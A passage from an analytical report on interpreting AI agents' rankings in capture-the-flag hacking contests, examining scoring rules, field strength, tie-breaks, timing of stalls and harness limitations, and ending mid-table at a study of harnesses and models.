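Differences in team size also make it hard to measure the skill of human teams. In *ctf glicko2*, niklasb applied Glicko-2, a rating system used for chess players, to the scoreboards of all the 2016 contests on CTFtime. Some teams had brought vastly different numbers of players to different events, which made their results hard to compare. niklasb therefore used only the top teams from each scoreboard, on the assumption that they had clearly tried. By that reasoning, ranks in the lower part of a scoreboard are a poor measure of skill, because a low-ranked team may just have stopped playing early. CAI's 859th place in Cyber Apocalypse was well outside the group that such a system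 would use.

### Judging how strong a field is

CTFtime gives each contest a weight, which looks like a ready-made measure of its strength. The weight determines how much the contest counts towards a team's yearly rating. Judging by the site's published scoreboards, a team earns:

**rating points = weight × (team's score ÷ winner's score + 1 ÷ team's place)**

A winner therefore receives points equal to twice the contest's weight. The winner of PlaidCTF 2024 received 190.38 points, so that contest had a weight of 95.19. The winner of the 2025 DEF CON final received 200 points, which implies a weight of 100.

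| Contest | Intended players | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON final 2025 | 12 finalist teams | 100 |
| PlaidCTF 2024 | experts | 95.19 |
| DEF CON qualifier 2025 | experts, open registration | 69.44 |
| DawgCTF 2025 | beginners | 69.00 |
| DEF CON qualifier 2026 | experts, open registration | 63.22 |
| CSAW qualifier 2025 | students and others, entry level | 16.47 |

The weights at the top and bottom of this table look sensible, but those in the middle don't. DawgCTF, which its organisers call introductory, has almost the same weight as the 2025 DEF CON qualifier, where Claude solved nothing, and a higher weight than the 2026 qualifier. A large field doesn't ensure a high weight, since the CSAW qualifier had 1,181 scoring teams in 2024 but a weight of only 16.47 in 2025.

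The way CTFtime sets the weights partly explains this. According to CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?*, its administrators set some weights and players vote on others. Voting opens when the contest starts and closes a week after it finishes, or at the end of the year if that comes first. In comments from a vote in August 2025, voters judged the challenges and the organisation. Several gave the contest close to the maximum because it was hard, while two gave it 35 and 30 because one challenge was unsolvable. Its final weight was 79.25 out of a possible 82.5. None of the quoted reasons concerned the strength of the other teams.

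Votes are also capped. A contest held for the first time can get at most 25, and an established Jeopardy contest at most 1.5 times its previous weight. A new contest that got the highest possible vote every year would go from 25 to 37.5, then 56.25, and reach about 84 only in its fourth year. A low weight for a new event such as AI vs. Humans would therefore be no evidence of who played in it. Codegate's 2026 final was still listed at zero while its weight was open to a vote, although almost all of its teams had qualified through a worldwide preliminary.

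A better check is to look for known teams on the scoreboard. The 12 teams in the DEF CON final are a convenient list, since all of them earned a place among the world's best that year. In PlaidCTF 2024, every team from second to seventh place later played in the 2025 DEF CON final. An AI entry that finished near those teams would have shown that it could compete with elite teams, which a high place in picoCTF could not show.

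Evaluators can also compare the AI with known teams, and casual entrants don't distort that comparison. In the invented example, the AI beat five of the 100 elite teams, and that stayed true when 2,000 casual teams joined and its percentile halved. Alongside the percentile, an evaluator could report how many DEF CON finalists finished above and below the AI. These counts need care, because strong teams merge, change their names and sometimes enter with only a few members, so finishing above a famous team's name doesn't always mean beating the full team that plays in Las Vegas.

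## Points, decay and ties

A team's rank also depends on how the organisers turn solves into points. An AI team could solve the same challenges against the same competitors in two contests and still finish in different places, if one contest gives equal points for every flag and the other gives more for flags that few teams capture.

### Fixed points

The simplest scoring rule gives every challenge the same value. Rapid7's *Congrats to the winners of the 2021 Metasploit community CTF* (2021) describes a contest with 18 challenges and a maximum of 1,800 points. The most-solved challenge had 260 solves and the least-solved had six, but both were worth 100 points. A flat score is a count of solves, so it is easy to interpret, but it gives no extra credit for finding a flag that few others found. It also produces many ties. Four teams had full marks, the next five had each missed one challenge,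 and the teams in 11th to 15th place had each missed three.

Other organisers set points by difficulty tier. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, one hard solve was worth 1,000 points, more than three easy ones. This rule is weak because organisers have to judge difficulty before anyone has played. If a challenge graded hard has an overlooked shortcut, every team that finds it gets 1,000 points for easy work. AI teams may gain more from such mistakes than people do, because organisers judge difficulty by how long a person would need.

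### Dynamic scoring

Dynamic scoring uses the teams' own results to decide what a challenge is worth. CTFd's *Dynamic Value*, part of the documentation for the contest software, gives this formula:

**value = initial + ((minimum − initial) ÷ decay²) × solves²**

The organiser sets a challenge's initial value, its minimum value, and its decay, which is the number of solves at which the challenge reaches its minimum. The software rounds fractional values up. Solves from hidden accounts, such as an administrator's, don't affect the value.

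With an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 50, (100 − 500) ÷ 50² is −0.16, so a challenge loses 0.16 points times the square of its number of solves. Ten solves take off 16 points and leave 484. The loss speeds up as more teams solve the challenge. The first 25 solves take off 100 points and the next 25 take off 300, which brings the value down to 100, where it stays however many more teams succeed.

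Suppose every easy challenge in a contest has at least 50 solves and is worth 100 points, and every hard one has 10 solves and is worth 484. A team that solves twelve easy challenges scores 1,200 points. A team that solves three easy and three hard ones scores 1,752, and so beats the first team with half as many solves.

This result depends on the shape of the curve, which varies between contests. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula*, from a 2026 contest, takes 10 points off an initial 500 for each solve until the value reaches 100. GZCTF, another contest platform, uses an exponential curve:

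**value = initial × (r + (1 − r) × e^((1 − solves) ÷ d))**

Here r is the lowest share of the initial value that a challenge can keep, and d controls how slowly the value falls. With r at 0.2 and d at 10, the exponential curve also runs from 500 down to about 100:

| Solves | CTFd, decay of 50 | SHEcurity | GZCTF, d of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 496 | 450 | 368 |
| 10 | 484 | 400 | 262 |
| 20 | 436 | 300 | 159 |
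| 30 | 356 | 200 | 122 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 102 |

All three contests would advertise challenges worth between 100 and 500 points, but they would not all choose the same winner. If each easy challenge has exactly 50 solves, the two teams score as follows:

| Rule | Twelve easy solves | Three easy and three hard |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, 100 points each | **1,200** | 600 |
| CTFd | 1,200 | **1,752** |
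| SHEcurity | 1,200 | **1,500** |
| GZCTF | **1,224** | 1,092 |

An AI team that quickly solves the challenges most other teams solve, and few others, is like the team with twelve easy solves. Its rank may therefore depend on a setting that the organisers chose without thinking about AI.

Organisers can also combine tiers with decay. EC-Council's *Challenge Scoring System* describes four tiers of challenges, which start at 10 to 500 points depending on difficulty and category, then lose value along the same parabola that CTFd uses. In Hack The Box's example, a challenge starts with 300 base points and 700 bonus points and loses value as more participants solve it.

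### Losing points after stopping

When a CTFd challenge loses value, it does so for every team that has solved it. The first solver and the fiftieth both end up with 100 points. According to EC-Council's rules, early solvers get more, but this would be true of the final scores only if they kept the old value. A team's score can therefore fall while the team is inactive. The organisers of BSidesSF, an annual contest attached to a San Francisco security conference, warn players about this in CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026).

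The loss can also change the order of two teams that have stopped playing. Suppose Team A has solved three challenges with 10 solves each, worth 1,452 points in total. Team B has solved nine challenges at the minimum value and one that no other team has solved, worth 1,400 in total. Team A is ahead when both teams stop playing. By the end of the contest, 50 teams have solved each of Team A's three challenges, so Team A's total has fallen to 300 points while Team B still has 1,400.

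Decay matters for AI teams that solve common challenges early and then stop. They lose rank as other teams collect more flags, and they can also lose points on the flags they already have. But two teams with identical solves lose the same amount, so decay hurts an AI team only against teams that solved rarer challenges.

### Steeper curves at KalmarCTF and LakeCTF

Some organisers have changed their scoring curves because of AI. Debono (2026) writes in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that AI now solves most Jeopardy challenges at the first attempt. Debono works at OtterSec, a security company that grew out of the contest scene and has put up $100,000 for new formats. The article describes one stopgap, used by KalmarCTF and LakeCTF, in which the curve is steeper and the gap between the maximum and minimum values is larger. This is meant to let a team win the contest with one challenge that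 people had to solve, if every team's AI had solved all the others.

If challenge values range from 500 points down to 100, a challenge that only one team has solved is worth five at the minimum value, so a rival with six more automated solves would still be ahead. With an invented range of 1,000 to 10, one unique solve would be worth 100 automated ones, which is more challenges than most boards contain.

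How early a challenge's value falls also matters. OtterSec also publishes contest software, and rCTF's *Scoring providers* lists six ways to calculate a challenge's value. The default is a moderate curve, and there is a gentler one and a steep one. A more drastic option gives the full value while a challenge has no more than two solves and nothing once it has three. A team could lead because of a challenge that only it and one rival had solved, then lose all of those points when a third team submitted the flag.

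Another option sets a challenge's value by the time of its first solve, regardless of how many teams solve it. A challenge that nobody solves until 80% of the contest has passed is worth the maximum. Under this rule, one fast AI team could make a challenge nearly worthless for everyone by solving it in the first few minutes.

A high rank under a steep curve is better evidence of expert ability than a high rank under flat scoring, because a team can't earn one by collecting common flags. A low rank is harder to interpret, because an AI team might solve nine-tenths of the board and still finish behind a team that solved half of it plus one very rare challenge. Debono doubts that steep curves will work for long, since models keep improving and a hard challenge loses value like the others once every team's AI can solve it.

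### First-solver bonuses and tie-breaks

Some contests award extra points for speed. By default, GZCTF adds 50% for the first team to solve a challenge, 30% for the second and 10% for the third. In its worked example of a challenge worth 800 points, the first four solvers receive 1,200, 1,026, 856 and 768. The first team gets 432 points more than the fourth for the same flag, even if they finished a minute apart.

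Such bonuses would favour AI agents, which can start on many challenges as soon as the contest opens. However, Hack The Box's current points system gives no reward for solving a challenge first, according to *What is a CTF?*, the help page for its contest platform. *CAI* reports that the agent of that name was the first to solve the ThreeKeys challenge in AI vs. Humans, four minutes ahead of a human team. Under GZCTF's default rule, that solve would have earned 50% more points and lifted CAI above any team with the same solves and no bonus.

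Where there are no bonuses, speed usually matters only in a tie. CTFd ranks the team that reached the tied score first above the others. GZCTF compares the times of the teams' last accepted flags, and Hack The Box favors the team that finishes its final challenge first. Under all three rules, only the time of a team's last flag matters. Suppose one team finds 18 flags in the first hour and its 19th on the second afternoon, while another finds all 19 at a steady pace by the first evening. The second team ranks higher, although the first was faster on most challenges.

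A tie-break can decide whether a team finishes in the top 5% or the top 10%. In *DoD Cyber Sentinel 2025*, a player describes coming 126th of 2,155 in a contest where places 104 to 128 all had 1,675 points. The top 5% ended at 107th place, so only four of the 25 tied players were in it. The organisers also cancelled the points for one challenge because of technical problems, which knocked at least one player out of the top ten.

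### The ceiling in AI vs. Humans

When many teams solve every challenge, points no longer separate them. In AI vs. Humans, 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, according to Hack The Box. No AI team solved more than 19, and the leading agents all missed the same one. With 19 solves, an AI team could rank no higher than 20th, which is where CAI finished.

CAI's "top 5%" depends heavily on how many human teams solved that one challenge. If ten more teams had solved every challenge, CAI would have come 30th, or in the top 7.4% of registered teams, with the same 19 flags at the same times. If the organisers had left the challenge out, CAI would have had full marks and its rank would have depended on its time. It was in sixth place during the first three hours, so it might have finished in about the top 1.5%.

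Every AI agent failed the same challenge. Anthropic reports that about 14% of the participating human teams solved it, which would be about 21 teams. If 19 of those had full marks, perhaps two solved that challenge but missed another, and so finished below CAI.

Hack The Box offered two guesses about why the challenge was so hard for the agents. The answer may have appeared only in the memory of a running program, where an agent that reads code without running it would never see it, or the program's instructions may have been deliberately scrambled. The first explanation is doubtful for CAI, whose developers tested it on Kali Linux, a system with tools for running and inspecting programs. The contest doesn't show whether the agents narrowly missed the flag or had no idea how to proceed.

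Time alone also separated the teams just below the ceiling. The ranks Petrov and Volkov published imply that 14 teams, human and AI, had 19 solves each and filled places 20 to 33, which range from the top 5.0% to the top 8.2% of registered teams.

Claude was one of the slower teams for a reason unrelated to its ability. The Anthropic researcher running it was moving flat and started it 32 minutes after the 48-hour contest opened. It came 30th of the 161 teams that Anthropic counted, in the top 18.6%. When Anthropic recalculated the result as though Claude had started on time, it came 22nd, in the top 13.7%. Anthropic also says that an on-time Claude would have been first among the AI teams. That conflicts with Petrov and Volkov's table, which puts CAI 20th and Palisade's own Claude Code entry 21st.

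Half an hour made much less difference to a team's rank slightly higher in the standings. CAI's developers say that it found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. If that team was the entry in 21st place, the two teams were neighbours in the standings despite the 30-minute gap, whereas Claude lost eight places over 32 minutes. The number of places lost depends on how many other teams happened to finish in the same half-hour.

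Teams have since reached the maximum score more often. At the annual contest for companies that Pogorelec describes, two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, although the challenges also changed between years. Debono argues that once AI can solve nearly everything, the remaining differences come from luck or from how much a team spends on running its models. Debono proposes scoring teams against each other instead. In a challenge Debono wrote in June 2026, teams worked out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then built cheats and bots to win matches, so there was no maximum score for every team to reach.

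### How many places one more solve is worth

The BSidesSF 2026 scoreboard lists 688 teams with at least one solve. The scores in its lower part are nearly all multiples of 100, so the easiest challenges had probably fallen to 100 points. A team that reaches a score late ranks behind the teams already tied at that score. The table shows where the last team in several of the ties would have ranked with one more 100-point solve just before the end.

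| Score | Place | Place with 100 more points | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 688 | 562 | 126 |
| 200 | 561 | 474 | 87 |
| 400 | 418 | 365 | 53 |
| 500 | 364 | 343 | 21 |
| 3,600 | 69 | 67 | 2 |

A team with one easy solve would have passed 18% of the field by getting a second. A team with 600 points, the equivalent of six easy solves, was in the top half, but reaching the top tenth took another 3,000 points. The top-tenth cutoff fell between 68th and 69th place, and both of those teams had 3,600 points.

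Near the top, one more solve may not change a team's rank. The team in 17th place was 179 points behind a large group tied for the lead. If it had earned those points in the last hour, it would have ranked last among the tied teams and still been 17th. Large gaps have the same effect. In a 473-team contest in August 2025, the top three teams scored 7,434, 6,851 and 4,422 points (CTFtime, 2025). At 500 points a challenge, the third team could have solved four more and still come third.

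In AI vs. Humans, the difference between 14 and 18 solves was about 31 places, or about eight places per solve. A 20th solve could have moved CAI up by anywhere from zero to 19 places, depending on when it came.

Cyber Apocalypse was more crowded around CAI's position. A student team reports in *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF* (2025) that it came 487th with 27,100 points, and Patel's team came 1,294th with 13,675. Those two teams were separated by roughly one place for every 17 points. Patel's team averaged 720 points for each of its 19 solves, so a typical extra solve was worth about 43 places. But points mattered more than the number of challenges solved, and CAI finished 435 places above Patel's team with only one more solve.

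CAI missed the top tenth of registered teams by 47 places, or one or two solves out of the 42 challenges it had left.

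## Fast early solves and later stalls

A team's rank also depends on when someone checks the scoreboard. In 2025, AI teams tended to rise in the rankings during the first hours of a contest and then fall.

The clearest case is Airbnb's June 2025 contest, for about 180 invited teams of up to five people. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within 60 minutes, which put it in fourth place, in the top 2%. Over the next two days it solved only two more while other teams kept solving challenges, and it finished 39th, in the top 22%. Anthropic doesn't say how long Claude ran after the first hour.

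Much of the early speed came from running several copies of Claude at once, each on a different challenge. A team of five people can work on about five challenges at a time, so its easy solves are spread over many hours, while an AI team can give every challenge its own agent. Whatever an agent can solve in under an hour is then solved in the first hour, leaving only harder challenges. The team's score would therefore level off even if the agents worked as well on the second day as on the first.

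### Why the length of a contest matters

In a hypothetical contest with 30 challenges, one AI team competes against 100 human teams. The AI team solves 15 challenges in the first hour and none after that. Ten strong human teams solve one challenge an hour, and thirty steady teams solve one every two hours. The other sixty give up before they reach ten solves.

| Contest ends after | AI team's solves | Each strong team's solves | Each steady team's solves | AI team's place |
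|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 15 | 4 | 2 | 1st |
| 24 hours | 15 | 24 | 12 | 11th |
| 48 hours | 15 | 30 | 24 | 41st |

The AI system has the same ability in every row, and only the organisers' choice of closing time moves it from first place to the top 41%. The *STRIATUM-CTF* agent won a four-hour contest, which shows that it was ahead after four hours but not whether it would have stayed ahead over a weekend.

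A long contest lowers an AI team's rank only if human teams can solve challenges that it can't. If the remaining challenges are too hard for everyone, the AI team keeps its early lead.

### Stalls, pauses and late starts

A team's score may stay flat because its agent is working without solving anything (a stall), because its operators have switched the agent off (a pause), or because they haven't started it yet. These cases look the same on a scoreboard, which records only correct flags, but only a stall is evidence of what the agent can't do.

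The 2025 runs of CAI, the agent from Alias Robotics, include all three. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list its best and final ranks in five contests:

| Contest | Contest length | CAI ran for | Best rank | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 48 hours | 3 hours | 6th | 21st (20th in Petrov and Volkov's table) |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 5 days | 3 hours | 22nd | 859th |
| Dragos | 48 hours | 24 hours | 1st | 6th |
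| Pointer Overflow | 64 days | 24 hours, spread over 60 | 14th | 21st |
| NeuroGrid, AI teams only | 78 hours (72 according to Hack The Box) | 43 hours | 1st | 1st |

CAI's largest apparent stall of the year, its fall from 22nd to 859th at Cyber Apocalypse, happened because its developers stopped it after three hours. It had 30 flags from 20 challenges by then and finished the contest with the same total. The "top 10%" from that contest therefore ranks a three-hour score against five days of play by other teams. CAI was one or two typical solves short of the top tenth of registered teams, and about 117 hours remained when the developers stopped it.

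Nobody knows whether CAI would have found them. Its solve rate dropped sharply in longer runs later that year, so extrapolating from the first three hours would overestimate its performance. But 859th place doesn't measure the most it could do in five days.

### The Dragos contest hour by hour

The industrial security company Dragos held its contest from 29 to 31 October 2025. More than 1,000 teams tried 34 challenges about attacks on industrial control systems. In Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, the developers give CAI's score at many points during the 48 hours. Here it is next to the score of the eventual winner, a human team called Gr1dGuardi4ns:

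| Hour | CAI | Gr1dGuardi4ns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8,700 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 11,700 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 13 | 15,100 | 17,100 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 |

CAI started slowly here, partly because people had to fetch the challenges and submit the flags. Twenty-six seconds after starting one 400-point reverse engineering task, CAI ran the search that revealed the flag. The scoreboard recorded it more than six minutes later, after CAI had run some unnecessary checks and a person had submitted the flag.

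CAI solved 9 challenges in the first hour and 14 in the next 6 hours. It held first place between hours 7 and 8 but solved only 7 more challenges after hour 8, the last at hour 20.3.

The developers give three different times for when CAI stopped: a pause around hour 10, a "strategic stop" at hour 20.3 and a pause in automated operation at hour 24. Its score rose by 3,800 points after hour 10, so it can't have stopped for good then. Most likely, it ran on and off after hour 10, stalled on its last two challenges from hour 20.3, and stayed off from hour 24.

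CAI had two challenges left when it paused at hour 24, "Kiddy Tags – 1" and "Moot Force". It had already attempted both, with human help on Moot Force. No team solved the first, and only the top three teams solved the second. The developers attribute CAI's sixth place to the pause, but judging by their own figures, another 24 hours would have raised its score only if it could have solved Moot Force.

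The teams in fourth and fifth place had the same 32 solves and 18,900 points as CAI but reached that score later. They probably still ranked above CAI because its operators took every available hint. Each hint deducted points, and the published totals don't include those deductions. If so, CAI lost two places because of hints and three because of Moot Force.

The developers' comparison of scoring rates is also misleading because it treats a pause as a stall. They give CAI 176 points an hour from hour 7 to hour 48, against 245 for the five teams that beat it, but CAI was off for 24 of those 41 hours. Between hours 7 and 24, CAI scored about 424 points an hour, while the same five teams averaged about 318. It was still outscoring most of its closest rivals when it ran out of challenges it could solve.

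### Would CAI have finished the Pointer Overflow board?

Pointer Overflow ran from 14 September to 16 November 2025 and had 635 teams. CAI entered on 4 November, day 51 of 64, when the three leading teams already had 93% to 96% of the 16,000 available points. It solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and finished with 58 solves and 11,500 points.

The late start is a weaker excuse than it seems, because CAI still had 12 days when it entered. Its developers ran it for 24 hours over a 60-hour period, then left it off as other teams passed it and it fell from 14th place to 21st.

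Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that CAI would have reached the full 16,000 points after about 80 hours. This roughly matches a straight-line projection, since CAI scored 11,500 points in 60 hours, or 192 an hour, and would reach 16,000 in 83 hours at that rate. But a straight line is a poor fit because CAI scored most of its points at the beginning.

CAI's rate fell from 5.2 solves an hour in its first 8.5 hours of operation to 0.9 in the remaining 15.5, when it made about 14 solves. It also scored more slowly, earning 8,700 points in the first 30 clock hours and 2,800 in the next 30. At that second rate, the missing 4,500 points would have taken another 48 hours, for a total of 108. If the rate had kept falling by two-thirds every 30 hours, CAI would have levelled off at about 12,800 points and never finished.

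Both alternatives are rough because the developers don't say how the operating hours were spread over the 60. But either is more plausible than assuming that a team solves the last quarter of a board as quickly as the first three quarters.

The same paper credits CAI with solving tasks 17 times as fast as the three leaders, but this figure compares CAI's first 8.5 hours with the leaders' last day. CAI had mostly easy tasks still to solve, while the leaders were on the last few hard ones. The comparison with the "31–54 days" that human teams needed is also flawed, because those are calendar days and nobody recorded how many hours the players worked.

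### Peak ranks

CAI's developers often highlight its best rank during a contest instead of its final rank. They report that, at its best ranks, CAI outperformed an average of 99% of teams across the five contests and was in the top 1% in four of them. Based on the field sizes in their table, the average is 98.6%, and CAI reached the top 1% in only three contests. Its final ranks give an average of 94.4%.

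That difference looks small because averaging five percentiles hides the large drops in rank. In Cyber Apocalypse, the number of teams ahead of CAI rose from 21 to 858.

A team's peak rank is the best rank it held during the contest, so it can never be worse than its final rank. Human teams have peaks too. In the Dragos contest, the human team Gr1dGuardi4ns led before CAI did and retook the lead by hour 10. Comparing one team's peak rank with other teams' final ranks gives that team an advantage unrelated to skill.

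Early standings also leave out strong teams that haven't started. In the Dragos contest, one team had no points after the first hour and finished ninth, while another had 300 and finished tenth.

A team's peak rank partly reflects its speed. CAI was the first team in the Dragos contest to reach 10,000 points, after 5.42 hours, about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team. Reporting that time would be clearer than reporting a rank that lasted an hour.

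NeuroGrid is the only contest where CAI finished at its peak rank. It was ranked only against other AI teams there, and they slowed down as well. One rival fell from 834 points an hour in the first 12 hours to 163 in the last 24. CAI scored about 3,470 points an hour in its first six hours and about 350 afterwards. The developers contrast the rival's decline with CAI's "787 pts/hour", but that figure is an average over CAI's whole run, so it doesn't show CAI's own slowdown.

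The paper also claims that CAI was 20 times faster than human teams at NeuroGrid, but the slower team in that comparison was another AI entry.

### What makes agents stall

Some slowing is normal because teams solve the easy challenges first. The five best human teams at Dragos also scored far less per hour after hour 7 than before it, and Anthropic found that Claude usually struggled with the same contest tasks as the human competitors. But the rising difficulty doesn't explain why the best people keep going for longer.

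One cause is lost context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and a contest lasting days produces far more than that. Anthropic had Claude write a summary of its progress whenever the window was nearly full, and a fresh copy continued from the summary. This mostly worked, but in one of the student defence contests, a server showed anyone who logged in an animated aquarium drawn in text characters, which filled Claude's context window. The automatic summary then covered the fish, and the next copy of Claude had no record that it was supposed to be logging in. In another defence contest, Claude eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" and stopped working on the task.

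*From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes more ordinary versions of the same problem. Agents without a reliable record of their work spend hours rediscovering things they already knew, overwriting working code and returning to theories they had disproved, while looking busy in their logs.

Missing tools cause other stalls. Some web attacks work only inside a full browser, so an agent that can only send requests and read replies can't carry them out. Others depend on two requests arriving at almost the same moment, which is hard to arrange with a harness that runs one command at a time.

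Tasks that need long interaction are hard for a different reason. In a blind SQL injection, the attacker can ask a website's database only yes-or-no questions, so reading out a password can take hundreds of requests. Each request depends on the earlier answers, so one mistake in the stored partial result spoils everything after it.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic entered a team of up to 32 agents, with little human help, in a 2026 collegiate defence contest against teams of eight students, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Anthropic's team came seventh of 11. Claude had come sixth of nine in the 2025 regional, so its relative place was about the same, though the opponents were different. Agents can divide a board of 30 separate challenges among themselves much more easily than they can divide the defence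 of one network over many hours.

The most stubborn stalls may occur when an agent never spots the flaw. Shapira summarises a 2026 test of several agent designs on 30 new web challenges. The planning component correctly identified the weakness in 23 of them, and the strongest designs solved 19. None of the designs recognised the weakness in the other seven. The agents repeatedly struggled with flaws in a site's business logic, where the software works as written but its rules can be abused, so there is no familiar technical pattern to search for.

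More running time helps with some stalls. Meta tested its Muse Spark 1.1 model on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from past contests. Shapira reports that a typical solve took about 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. The hardest challenges it solved had median budgets of 240,000 to 360,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising as budgets approached a million tokens per attempt. An agent that has produced nothing for an hour may therefore need only a larger budget. If an operator switches it off, the unfinished attempt will look like a limit on what the agent can do.

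CAI's developers call the challenges it still fails to solve "the last 5%" and say they need cultural knowledge, are deliberately confusing or have hidden dependencies between stages. That figure is close to CAI's result at Dragos, where it missed two of 34 challenges, but at Pointer Overflow it missed more than a quarter of the points.

### Where agents stalled in 2026

The stall seen in the 2025 runs has largely disappeared on easy and medium challenges. BSidesSF's 2026 contest had 52 challenges, and 16 teams solved all of them. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by a player from a security consultancy, estimates that the top ten teams had fully automated their solving. Teams solved most challenges within minutes of their release, and at least 25 teams solved each one. The year before, only the winning team had come close to solving every challenge. The same player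 came fifth in 2025 while competing alone, and estimated that they would have finished about 75th in 2026 without a language model.

At BearcatCTF 2026, a team of agents worked unattended for 24 hours and solved 40 of 44 challenges, according to its builder, Qiushi, in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*. It came 20th of 362. The agents solved about nine-tenths of their challenges, whereas Claude had solved half of those in Airbnb's June 2025 contest before it stopped making much progress, although the two contests may have differed in difficulty.

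Fast early solves also set a team apart less than they used to. Pogorelec reports that in Hack The Box's annual contest for companies, the median solve came 13.8 hours after the start in 2026, down from 26 hours two years earlier. The challenges and the entrants changed too, so AI may explain only part of the drop. But if human teams also solve the easy tasks on the first morning, an AI team gains fewer places by doing so.

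In April, the consultancy Include Security judged that AI working alone still couldn't solve most challenges at DEF CON or hxp, two harder contests for experts, although agents had solved hxp's cryptography challenges by themselves. It based this judgement on contests held in August and December 2025. Players from a semi-retired top team told the consultancy that AI still struggled with attacks on symmetric ciphers, for which there are few published solutions; software with poor or misleading documentation; and "guessy" challenges, where the solver must guess the author's idea from few clues.

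The DEF CON qualifier of May 2026 had a good example of that last kind. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) is an account by members of a joint Brazilian team. The team had about 73 participants, used AI under human direction and came 28th of 686 with 20 solves. One challenge, "night-owl", was a 20-second radio recording that supposedly came from a classroom quiz system. The players worked out how the signal jumped between frequencies and found 68 short bursts in it.

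An agent then fitted the bursts to a grid of 32 tones. The fit looked so tidy that the team treated the tones as a five-bit code for a while. When the decoded text made no sense, the players handed the search to agents, which tried substitution ciphers, timing patterns and many other ideas without success. Each burst's tone in fact stood directly for one character, in an alphabet of roughly 256 tones, and discarding everything except lowercase letters and underscores revealed the flag. The Brazilian players learned this only after the contest, from another team's published solution.

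The agents did better on the "rfc1149a" challenge, which consisted of photographs of network traffic printed on paper strips. People typed in the bytes by hand through the night. The strips were missing a login cookie, but one player realised that a checksum elsewhere in the traffic limited what the cookie could be. The calculation also needed the exact second the server had replied. After two players guessed wrong, a third asked an agent to work it out from other timestamps, and its answer led to the flag. In this team's experience, agents could supply a missing step in a hard challenge, but they could also spend hours working from a wrong assumption that they shared with the people directing them.

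Results from the DEF CON final in August are less informative about stalls, because a team's rank doesn't show which attacks people found and which their agents found. 김 (2026), in *세계 해킹 올림픽서 순수 한국팀 첫 세계 2위...'데프콘 34'서 시선*, reports that an all-Korean team came second for the first time, and that Korean hackers also played for the teams in third, fourth, fifth, seventh, ninth and twelfth place.

In a car-hacking side contest at the same convention, the Korean company AUTOCRYPT beat a field of 83 teams and completed every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours, using several AI agents alongside its staff, according to ThreatCluster's *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (2026). Walford's *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking* (2026) reports that no team had completed that contest before. These are the company's claims about its own win, and they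 don't show how far the agents would have got without people.

Some organisers now try to cause the stall. The on-site final of TISC, a contest held at DEF CON's first Singapore event in April 2026, gave 50 qualifiers six hours for five challenges. A finalist writes in *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026) that the organisers had worked hard to make the challenges difficult for language models, and that holding the final in one room allowed tasks that an online contest couldn't offer.

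The autumn contests with published results add little evidence about how far AI teams get before they stall, because people won them, with AI as part of the event. 이데일리's *한국 화이트해커팀, 대만 국제 해킹대회 우승…AI 보안 실력 입증* (2026) reports that a Korean team won a November contest in Taiwan that included AI-aided detection of attacks. South Korea's AI hacking-defence contest drew 260 teams, and its 40 finalists had a hidden task of designing agents that would solve security problems on their own (안, 2026, *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, on the 2 December awards).

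The most recent rank for an unattended agent among elite human teams appears to be from Codegate in July. That agent was seventh on the first afternoon but finished 18th. The published ranks can't show whether it stalled or only slowed down more than its opponents.

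## What the AI entry consisted of

A contest rank reflects the whole entry, which includes the model, the harness around it, the money and time it could use, and the people who built and ran it. In March 2025, the same Palisade agent placed 21st in one contest and 2,496th in another a week later.

### A harness that couldn't reach the server

The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with a prompt for hacking contests. It solved 19 of 20 challenges in AI vs. Humans but only 5 of 62 in Cyber Apocalypse.

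Petrov and Volkov attribute the poor result to a harness that they hadn't designed to work with outside machines. This limitation put about two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges (roughly 41) largely out of the agent's reach, however good its model was.

The harness accounts for only part of the fall. The agent could still work normally on about 21 challenges, and its five solves are only about a quarter of that number. Cyber Apocalypse also had harder challenges and more categories than AI vs. Humans.

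A low rank can mean that the model lacks the skill or that poor elicitation kept it from using the skill, and the scoreboard looks the same in both cases. A high rank is less ambiguous, because if an unattended agent solves 19 challenges, its model can solve at least those 19 with the right software, and perhaps more with better software.

### Four harnesses and three models

Tang and colleagues at IBM and William & Mary, an American university, tested harnesses and models separately in a study published in February 2026. They held a live 24-hour contest on campus with 95 participants and ran AI agents on the same 17 challenges alongside it. The challenges were new, so nobody had published solutions.

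Two of the four harnesses were research agents built for hacking contests, one from New York University (NYU) and one from the makers of the Cybench benchmark. The other two were Claude Code and a proprietary security assistant that had done well at NeuroGrid. Each harness ran with three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

Every combination got up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time. For Sonnet the limits were $3, $5 and $10. They were higher for Opus, which costs more to run, and lower for Haiku. The scores below, out of 7,700, follow from the number of easy, medium and hard challenges that each combination solved:

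| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
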